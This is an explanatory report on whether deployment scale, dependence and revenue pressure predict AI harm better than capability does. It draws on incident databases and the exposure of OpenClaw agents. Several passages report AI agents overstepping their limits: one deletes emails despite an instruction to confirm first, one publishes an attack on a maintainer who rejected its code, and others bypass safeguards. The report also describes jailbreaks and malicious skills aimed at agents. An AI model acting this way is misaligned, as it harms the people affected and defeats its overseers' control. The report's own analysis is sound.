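# Deployment scale and AI harm: why failures in personal projects stay small and failures in commercial systems spread

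## What is being compared, and what makes a harm large?

AI harm is damage to people, property or institutions in which the behaviour of an AI system played a direct part. Its size depends partly on the system and partly on where people use it. Developers have mostly focused on the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that their safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do, such as helping to make weapons or speeding up AI research, and on a few bad tendencies. Researchers who start from recorded accidents tend to look at the setting instead. The two approaches lead to different forecasts of where harm will come from and different rules for preventing it.

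Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that can take actions, such as running commands) to free some space on her laptop. The agent confuses two folders and deletes a month of photographs. She notices within a minute and restores most of them from a spare drive. Now suppose a company gives the same agent, built on the same model, access to its servers. The agent again confuses two folders, and deletes the database behind an appointment service that 300 clinics use. Nobody at the company notices until the clinics call. By then receptionists have sent patients home, and the newest backup is a day old. The model is no more capable in the second case and makes the same mistake.

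The claim that generalises from such pairs is that scale of deployment, dependence and pressure for revenue predict AI harm better than capability does. It bundles three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Scale: how many people, decisions or machines a system reaches tells more about the harm to expect than how capable the system is.
- Dependence: so does the extent to which others rely on the system and cannot do without it.
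- Revenue pressure: so does the developer's or operator's need to earn or save money with it soon.

### The terms

Personal tinkering means building or running an AI system for oneself, with no customers and no organisation relying on it. Commercial deployment means offering a system to customers, or running it in a company's own operations, for revenue or savings. A benefits office that automates decisions to cut costs counts as commercial here. The distinction is not between small and large systems, since a firm may deploy a tool to six employees, and a hobbyist may publish one that thousands download, at which point it is no longer only tinkering.

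Deployment scale is the number of people, decisions or machines that a system reaches. A workflow is load-bearing when other people or systems depend on it and cannot quickly replace it when it fails. A system can have large scale without being load-bearing, like a joke generator with ten million users, or be load-bearing at small scale, like the software that schedules one hospital's operating theatres.

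Capability is the best a model can do, as measured by tests, regardless of who uses it. It differs from reliability, which is how often the model gets ordinary work right, and from propensity, researchers' term for a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as inventing facts. A model can become much more capable and still make the same mundane mistake with folders.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the fullest recent defence of the negative half of the claim, that capability is a poor guide. Hoffmann drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports of harm and near misses, and checked her categories against a random sample of 200. Simple AI failures (errors, malfunctions, bias) were involved in 89 of the 200. She concluded that the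 risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that the context, manner and governance of design, testing and deployment matter more.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on many examples of harm by simple, single-purpose systems rather than on a computed correlation. The examples prove that a system can do damage without being powerful, but they don't show that power adds little, since simple systems may appear often in the records only because there are more of them. Hoffmann's rival explanation, context and governance, overlaps with scale and dependence but is not the same as either.

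### The factors of expected harm

Expected harm is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. For a system in use it is a product:

expected yearly harm = uses per year × chance of failure per use × damage per failure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure for deliberate misuse, with attempted attacks in place of uses and successful attacks in place of failures. They multiply the result by a number for how freely the developer releases the model. This number is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher if the model is published for anyone to copy and alter. They note that their values are illustrative guesses, but the form of the equation matters here because it multiplies reach by capability, so the harm is zero if either one is zero.

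The damage from each failure also depends on how long it takes someone to notice and undo it. Engineers who keep online services running already account for this. In *Know thy enemy*, a guide from Google's reliability team, Brown calculates the yearly loss from a fault by adding the time to detect it and the time to repair it, then multiplying the sum by the number of times it occurs in a year and the share of users it affects. A fault that occurs five times a year, takes 20 minutes to notice and 40 to repair, and affects a quarter of users is equivalent to 75 minutes of full outage a year. If nobody notices it for ten hours each time, the total rises to 800 minutes.

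Wrong decisions can go unnoticed much longer than outages. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

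The scale part of the claim concerns the first factor, the number of uses. Dependence concerns the damage per failure, especially how long it lasts, since people who have no substitute keep losing until the failure is repaired. Revenue pressure mainly affects the chance of failure, if a company in a hurry tests less, but it also affects the number of uses, if the company sells faster than it can fix problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes this mechanism in its definition of "competitive dynamics", in which developers race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. The experts rated the severity of this risk as defined, which gives the hypothesis some support but does not measure the effect.

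Capability affects every factor rather than being a separate one, and not always in the same direction. A more capable model fails less often at a given task, but it also attracts more users, who give it harder tasks where mistakes do more harm. It can also help an attacker make more attempts, succeed more often and do more damage each time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that greater capability may strengthen safeguards. This is why *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

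Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, works out one of these routes mathematically. A firm in his model chooses how broadly to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its expected loss from a breach is

α/(α + d) × λαθ

where θ is the capability of the AI and λ stands for how badly a breach hurts. The fraction is the chance of a breach, and the rest is the damage. Deployment appears in both, because a broader deployment gives attackers more places to enter and more to ruin once inside. Capability appears only in the damage, and only by way of an assumption: firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act, before their controls have caught up. Where a firm restricts each system to the access its task requires, capability drops out of the loss altogether.

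With security spending fixed, doubling deployment in this formula multiplies the expected loss by between two and four, while doubling capability only doubles it. This difference supports the claim less than it appears to, because much of it depends on how capability is measured, and capability has no natural unit. Choi sets access equal to capability for convenience. If access instead grew with the cube of capability, doubling capability would multiply the loss by eight. He also grants that surveys of lax access controls, including one in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, do not establish that access rises with capability.

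When harm is the product of reach, chance of failure and damage per failure, the factor that varies most from system to system accounts for most of the differences in harm, and so predicts harm best. A tool with ten million users has a million times the reach of a tool with ten. The chance of failure usually varies much less. A system that fails once in ten uses, for example, fails only a hundred times as often as one that fails once in a thousand. Damage per failure can vary about as widely as reach. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) lists AI losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Allen attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, which stretches the category, since one is a copyright case and another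 a $25 million fraud with faked video, but the range is still wide enough to rival that of reach. If capability predicts harm better than scale does, the most likely reason is that it makes single failures or misuses much worse.

The number of harmful responses can grow even as the failure rate falls. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. The number of conversations, which they call exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur), rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33% as OpenAI improved its models' replies, but their number still rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. At the 2024 rate, it would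 have reached 7.2 million.

These figures apply OpenAI's own data to every other chatbot, and they count bad replies, not injuries. Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% of the weight to their interpretation that harm per use is falling while exposure grows. The case also does not compare scale with capability directly, because the improvement was in the models' propensity to answer well. But it shows how the total number of bad replies can rise while the product gets safer, which a count of incidents alone would not reveal.

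### Independent and shared faults

So far the arithmetic concerns averages. Scale also changes the worst case, and there it matters whether failures happen separately or together.

Suppose a million users each face a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1,000. If the failures are independent, like breakdowns of unrelated laptops, about 1,000 users lose money in a typical year, for a total of about $1 million. This total varies little from year to year. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about $32,000, so a total of $1.2 million would be extremely rare.

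Now suppose all million users share one fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year and affects everyone when it does. Nobody loses anything in 999 years out of 1,000, and losses total $1 billion in the remaining year. The average loss is still $1 million a year and no individual user faces a greater risk than before, but the standard deviation is now about $32 million, a thousand times larger. The record also becomes misleading, because someone who watched this system for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing no losses.

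Insurers depend on this difference. They can cover house fires because houses mostly burn one at a time, so premiums from the many pay for the losses of the few. Allen quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses" at once. In Allen's words, the pool then proves to be "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". Using several suppliers may help less than it seems to. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, reports on a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration, where many firms rely on one provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it records informed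 concern rather than actual losses. Real systems fall between the two extremes of the example, since different models share only some of their errors.

A shared tool can also improve the average outcome while making the worst case worse. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, a student prize essay at Cambridge, argues that AI improves the typical decision in an organisation, but that employees who defer to the same tool make mistakes at the same time.

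In the example of the million users, the average loss stayed the same only because each loss was the same size whatever happened to everyone else. Often the size of one loss depends on the others. Suppose a hospital has a records system and a backup, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If one fails alone, the disruption costs $10,000. If both fail, the hospital must turn away emergencies, at a cost of $10 million. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on one day in a million, and the expected cost is about $30 a day. If both run on the same model and fail from the same cause, they fail together on one day in a thousand, and the expected cost is $10,000 a day. Each system is as reliable as before, but the expected cost is more than 300 times higher because the backup can no longer take over when the main system fails.

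When many people depend on one system, its wide use removes the substitutes they would otherwise turn to, so their losses make each other worse. But sharing a system can also lower the average loss by shortening the time until a failure is fixed. A developer who finds a fault common to a million copies may be able to repair all of them in an afternoon, whereas a million separate faults would need a million repairs.

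### What would count against the claim

Total harm rises with use almost by definition, so a chart showing incidents and users rising together is not evidence for the claim. A single disaster, whether at a large company or a small one, doesn't settle it either. A fair test varies one factor and holds the others constant.

The best tests of the claim about scale compare systems with similar capability but very different reach, and systems with similar reach but very different capability. If harm differed little in the first comparison and greatly in the second, the claim would be wrong. It would also be wrong about the harms that matter most if the worst ones regularly came from powerful models that only a few people used and nobody depended on.

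The claim about dependence is wrong if breakdowns in workflows that people rely on do no more harm than breakdowns elsewhere, perhaps because operators who know that others rely on them keep good fallbacks. The claim about revenue is wrong if companies under heavy commercial pressure cause no more harm per use than companies, public agencies or volunteers who run comparable systems without that pressure. Commercial operators might do better, since they can pay for testing and have customers to lose.

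The claim could also fail if capability drives deployment by making people more likely to adopt a system. Reach would then predict harm well, but only because it carried the effect of capability, and a rule that capped users but ignored the model would leave the underlying cause in place. (In Choi's model, a better AI can instead lead a firm to deploy less where a breach would be ruinous.) Cases where only one thing changed could separate these possibilities: a developer opened an unchanged model to many more people, or replaced the model behind a service whose users stayed the same. If harm rose sharply when the model was replaced but barely changed when more people gained access, capability would be the better predictor.

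## What do records of AI incidents show?

Public databases now list thousands of AI incidents, events in which an AI system contributed to harm. They are the obvious place to test whether reach and dependence predict harm better than capability does. They document the harms that journalists notice well, but they are a poor guide to risk because they contain almost no information about how often people used each system without trouble.

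### How three databases collect and classify events

The AI Incident Database, launched in November 2020, relies on contributors to send in reports, mostly news articles, and on editors to merge reports of the same event into one entry. Mengesha and colleagues put the total at 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By then the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically. In late September 2026, the newest entry on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was numbered 1697, but this number is a label, not an exact count.

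The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor instead. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model sorts the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant material. By mid-2026 the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, probably in part because software can process more news than volunteers. But the monitor also counts some events more than once, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window and a follow-up article a week later can become a new incident.

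The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, and adds no incidents of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. The model first summarises an incident and sorts it by cause and type of risk. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each kind of harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in news reports had skewed its ratings. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

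The number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database has grown by more than half each year in recent years. The database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, according to Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, after averaging more than 300 over the preceding months, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

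Some of this growth comes from increased attention, as Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so coverage of AI in general has grown faster than coverage of harm. The database's editors also keep finding old cases, such as the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant, which local television reported in October 2022 and they added in September 2026.

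### Six ways in which AI does harm

Hoffmann's October 2025 study is the fullest attempt to explain how the recorded harms came about. She started from incidents that researchers at her centre had already annotated, 214 of them according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). For each incident, the researchers had traced a "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the damage. An event counted only if the system's behaviour led directly to the harm. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns, which she calls mechanisms, in these chains.

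| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real women |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system that its developer did not intend for harm | Forum users faking celebrities' voices with a commercial voice generator |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker subverts the system | Users tricking ChatGPT into explaining how to commit crimes |
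| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased results | Software that wrongly labelled defendants as likely to reoffend |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the system's errors do not | Reviewers upholding false accusations of cheating against visa holders |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage where people use it | Scheduling software that left Starbucks staff with erratic hours |

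Hoffmann also checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents, because the first incidents were not randomly selected and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failure was the most common mechanism in the sample, but some incidents involved several mechanisms, so the counts overlap. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. Most of the harm was unintentional, although her rules slightly favour that result because she assumed harm was unintentional when she could not tell harm by design from integration harm.

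Several cases show that dependence on a model can cause harm even when the model is not advanced. NarxCare, a tool built on prescription records, scores American patients on their risk of opioid misuse. Its maker says the score should only inform doctors' decisions. But many states require doctors to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some the police can search the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore follow the score closely, and patients in real pain go without medicine. A simpler or more sophisticated score would have much the same effect if doctors were still afraid to overrule it.

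Chicago police adopted ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. This harmed callers who had nothing to do with the system, because its alerts and their calls relied on the same limited number of officers.

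### The evidence for a weak correlation

Hoffmann calls the correlation between capability and harm weak, but she could not have computed it, because that requires measuring both for every incident. The framework behind the annotations, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, left the severity and spread of harm to future versions. Capability data is also hard to obtain, since outsiders can seldom tell which model a system runs on.

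The single-purpose systems she relies on instead can also be very capable at their one task. Facial recognition software can compare one face with millions of others, which no detective can do, and the database has at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Such software looks weak only by the measure policymakers often use, the computing power that went into a model. Her cases are therefore a better reason to oppose laws that single out models by computing power than to doubt that capability predicts harm.

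Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, reached a similar conclusion from mostly different records. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Harm occurred together with failures of deployment, governance and use more often than with defects in a model. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student carrying it. The software's ordinary mistake led to harm because the procedure sent armed police before anyone had checked the picture.

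Like Hoffmann, Jiao and colleagues counted cases and fitted no statistical model. They also call their findings about causes provisional, because two annotators working separately agreed only moderately on them. Their method can also overlook capability even when it was necessary for a harm, because they assigned each incident one main cause, the one closest to the harm. When students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nudes of their classmates with a commercial app, the main cause was malicious use. That is reasonable, but the students could not have done it before image generators became good enough.

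### The largest group of incidents is misuse

The MIT tracker sorts the same kind of events differently. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed its 1,498 incidents as of 10 June 2026.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
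| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Misuse is the most common category under the MIT scheme, whereas failure was the most common in Hoffmann's sample. This is partly because the two classify incidents differently. Hoffmann counts biased and false output as failure, while the MIT scheme has separate domains for discrimination and misinformation. Together with system failures, those two domains make up half of the incidents in the MIT data.

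The 567 cases of malicious use still fit poorly with the claim that scale and dependence drive harm. Four of the five newest entries in the AI Incident Database in late September 2026 concerned people who misused a tool. Two police officers had used Flock Safety licence-plate readers to track women. A man in Florida had been arrested over fake nudes of a former neighbour, and an attacker in Zürich had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three children. The readers and ChatGPT are widely used commercial products, yet each case hurt only a few people.

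Wide reach helps explain why there are many such cases, since a product with more users will also have more malicious ones, but it does not make any single case larger. One officer's stalking does not cause another's, so the harms are independent. Dependence explains even less, because the victims did not rely on the tool and may never have used it.

Capability plausibly matters a good deal. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake video has been involved in more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Over that time deepfakes became more convincing and easier to make, so the rise could reflect capability, reach or both. In a clearer case, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December 2025 let users sexualise pictures of real women and minors. By one estimate, Grok was soon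 making 6,700 such images an hour. The update changed the product's behaviour, but Grok could produce so many images only because it already had many users. Whether the update added a capability or removed a safeguard depends on how those terms are defined.

Many of these records also don't identify the AI tool involved, so they can't be sorted into personal projects and commercial deployments. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used. The scammers may have subscribed to a commercial service or run a free model on a home computer.

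### How concentrated is severe harm?

Most incidents have low severity ratings. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1, or negligible, and only ten are rated 5, the highest rating. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a rating of 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type.

Giudici and colleagues measured concentration with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They counted how many incidents had each of the five severity ratings, separately for three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred harm), and then calculated how unevenly the incidents were spread over the ratings. The index is highest when all incidents have the same rating, whether that is negligible or catastrophic, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the harm was severe. With five ratings and three pathways, the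 maximum value of their formula is 0.462.

Environmental harm scores 0.461, the highest of the ten categories, because its ratings vary little. Only one incident is rated above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. Malicious content scores lowest, at 0.359, because its ratings vary more. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean greater severity. On another measure, which rises as ratings become more severe, malicious content ranks first for direct harm and environmental harm ranks last.

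Neither measure can show whether a few disasters account for most of the damage, because that requires amounts, such as deaths or dollars. The ratings only rank incidents. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and a 4 for privacy is not equivalent to a 4 for physical harm.

The ratings are also unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was weak. In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

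### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an event must pass to become a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who reports it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply, so if 80% of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, 26% of a system's incidents end up in the database. If 40% pass each filter, only 0.4% do. Two such systems with the same number of incidents would differ 64-fold in the records.

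An incident in which a famous company's chatbot shocks an English-speaking customer passes these filters easily, but a hobbyist whose agent deletes a folder of photographs has no reason to contact a journalist. If hobbyists seldom appear in the databases, that is not evidence that their failures are rare. The failures that do appear will mostly be those that grew large or looked strange, so they are weak evidence of the usual size of hobbyists' failures.

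Companies also keep much of their information about incidents private. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards or acted without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026). Marcus (2026) pointed out in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most had caused no known real-world harm.

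Even recorded incidents are hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover thousands of people. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries that described a broad pattern, which a count of entries would treat as equal to a single injury.

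Incident records seldom include slow harm, because no single event makes the news. Hoffmann mentions students who rely on AI too much to learn, and the effect of AI companions on people's relationships. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody notices the pattern in that time. These harms build up across many users, so leaving them out probably makes scale look less important than it is. Hobbyists' mishaps are also missing from the records, which makes commercial systems look worse by comparison. Nobody has measured either error, so it is unclear which is larger.

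### Counts without exposure

The most serious gap is exposure, the amount of use behind a count of incidents. Visitors to the OECD's monitor can filter incidents by industry, type of harm, the people affected and how autonomously the system acted, but not by how many people used it. Without that number nobody can calculate a rate. Invented figures for three systems show how much this matters:

| System | Uses per year | Incidents | Incidents per million uses |
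|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | 100 million | 50 | 0.5 |
| Specialist tool | 2 million | 10 | 5 |
| Hobby project | 20,000 | 1 | 50 |

The assistant has by far the most incidents but the lowest rate. If it were as unreliable as the hobby project, the same number of users would have had 5,000 incidents instead of 50. These figures fit equally well with the claim that scale predicts total harm and the view that wide deployment makes systems safer, perhaps because large companies can afford more testing. Readers can't determine from a list of incidents alone whether a system has many because it is dangerous or because it is widely used.

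Hoffmann's comparison of simple and advanced systems has the same problem. If simple systems outnumbered advanced ones by a thousand to one, and each advanced system caused a hundred times as many incidents as each simple one, simple systems would still account for ten of every eleven incidents.

The yearly growth in incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much AI was used. The AI Incident Database recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that Americans' use of chatbots tripled. If the use of every kind of AI had also tripled, incidents per use would have fallen by almost half. But chatbot use is a poor guide to the use of other AI in the database, which includes cars, cameras and software that people never knowingly use.

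### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test the claim directly if they had a list of deployed systems, including those that harmed nobody. For each system and year they would record the harm done, the number of users, how badly people would cope without the system, and how capable it was. They could then estimate an equation such as

log(harm) = a + b₁ × log(users) + b₂ × dependence + b₃ × capability + error

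where each b measures how much harm changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Most systems would have no recorded harm in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers would have to estimate the chance of any harm first and its size second.

A positive b₁ would prove little, because b₁ equals 1 even if every use carries the same risk and doubling the users only doubles the harm. A value above 1 would mean that harm grows faster than use, as one would expect if large systems fail in ways that small ones do not. A value below 1 would suggest that larger deployments are safer per use.

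To find out which factor best predicts harm, the researchers could fit the equation to earlier years and use it to forecast harm in later ones. They would then leave out one factor at a time and see which omission reduces the forecasts' accuracy most. They would also need to fit the equation without the number of users. More capable models attract more users, so an equation that holds the number of users constant leaves out any harm that capability causes by making a system more popular.

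The present databases could not support such a study. They don't record how many users a system has or how much people depend on it, and no common test of capability covers a chatbot, a face matcher and a benefits formula. Journalists also watch popular systems more closely, which would inflate b₁. The worst harms are too rare as well. By a common rule of thumb, a statistical model needs about ten events for each factor it estimates, so the ten incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm would be enough to estimate only one of the three factors.

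Self-driving cars may be the best place to start. Mengesha and colleagues count vehicle crash filings among the few authoritative sources on AI harm, and Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, publishes how far its cars have driven. Crashes per mile could show whether a fleet becomes safer or more dangerous as it grows. They would be much less useful for studying dependence, since a passenger whose driverless taxi breaks down can usually call another car.

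## Why do a hobbyist's failures usually stay small, and when do they not?

The incident databases contain too few private failures to show how large such failures usually are. We can instead look at what stops a mistake on one person's computer from spreading, and at the hobby projects where mistakes spread anyway.

### Four barriers around a private project

Nobody else depends on most personal projects, so if the program breaks, only its owner has to do without it. The program can reach only the files and accounts that the owner opened to it, and the owner is usually close enough to notice trouble and stop it. The mistake also stays where it happened because nothing copies it to other machines.

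Having no dependents and not being copied are properties of the setting. A project that others rely on is no longer private, and ordinary programs do not install themselves elsewhere. While both barriers hold, an accident can cost at most about what one person owns or has access to. (The limit does not apply to someone who deliberately turns a highly capable model on other people.)

Whether a hobbyist's agent has limited permissions depends on the owner's habits. Running the agent in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and keeping passwords out of it limits the damage it can do. But many people run agents on the laptop they use for everything, logged in to their email, bank and employer. Their losses stay small only if the agent happens not to touch anything valuable.

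Whether a hobbyist notices a failure in time is mostly luck. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Fortune, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. Yue was close enough to step in, but another owner was asleep when an agent got stuck retrying a task and used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI providers bill for, in six hours. That owner lost some money, whereas an agent running unwatched in a company's systems can delete data that thousands of customers need.

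A safeguard that protects an agent's operator may not protect anyone else. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published an attack on his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on the Longterm Wiki, the operator had put the agent in a sandbox with its own accounts to keep the operator's data from leaking, and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. Neither the sandbox nor the operator protected Shambaugh, though the harm was still small because it fell on one man's reputation.

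### How many copies of OpenClaw were exposed?

OpenClaw is the best recent test of what happens when very many people run a private project. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version as a weekend project and released it in November 2025. Users send it requests through a chat app such as WhatsApp, and it uses a language model from a company such as Anthropic to carry them out by reading files, running commands or sending emails. Cruz recounts in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that Steinberger called it a hobby project and warned that most non-technical people should not install it. By May 2026 it was the sixth most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

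By default OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Many owners wanted to reach it from anywhere, so they rented a server and opened the control page to the internet, sometimes by switching off a protection that blocked this. Security companies call such a copy exposed, meaning that a stranger can reach the control page, whether or not anyone has got in.

Cruz, of the security company Bitsight, and Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* published early counts of exposed copies of OpenClaw. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* and Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported two more counts from a third company, SecurityScorecard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later figure from Censys' data, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper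 on classifying agents, cites the highest count.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies | Counted by | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Bitsight | Every distinct copy seen in daily scans |
| February | 28,663 | SecurityScorecard | Internet addresses with a control panel |
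| February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Copies facing the internet |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | Copies that answered a probe that day |
| Late March | More than 500,000 | Not stated | Copies found in "live checks" |

Some of the difference is due to growth, since Censys saw the number of copies rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Much of the rest comes from how the two companies counted. Bitsight added up all the copies it had seen over 13 days, including any that had since gone offline. Censys' January search covered only the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, so it would have missed copies that already showed the name OpenClaw, which the project had adopted a day earlier. Bitsight's daily scans checked only the program's usual port, the numbered channel on which it receives connections, and would have missed copies on any other. No scan can find a copy that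 accepts connections only from its own machine, so the total number of installations is unknown.

CyberDesserts infers that exposure fell by 53% from the February peak to the March count as owners heeded the warnings. That is plausible, but the two numbers come from different companies, and *ASTELD* gives a figure eight times higher than the March count for the same weeks.

Estimates of how many copies an attacker could have taken over differ much less. SecurityScorecard put the number at 12,812 in February, or 45% of the addresses it had found. *ASTELD* cites more than 15,000 in late March, about 3% of its much larger total. Censys found that most exposed copies still required a token, a secret code, for access. That protection could be weak, because OpenClaw accepted a one-letter token when Cruz tried it.

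### Malicious add-ons

Owners who kept their copy off the internet could still let an attacker in by installing a malicious add-on. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach the agent a new task. People share them through ClawHub, a public registry where anyone with an account more than a week old could publish. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The add-ons stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

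*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,157 add-ons that ClawHub listed on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1%. Two publishers had made 88% of the malicious ones. By mid-July the registry had removed everything those two had published, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable there. But new ones kept arriving, and in June *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several, including two that steal data from Apple computers.

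The attacks needed little sophistication. *MalSkillBench* (2026) sorted 703 malicious add-ons by what they did, and 87% simply delivered malware, mostly of a kind long seen in other software registries. OpenClaw let the attackers reach many people who installed strangers' instructions on machines full of passwords.

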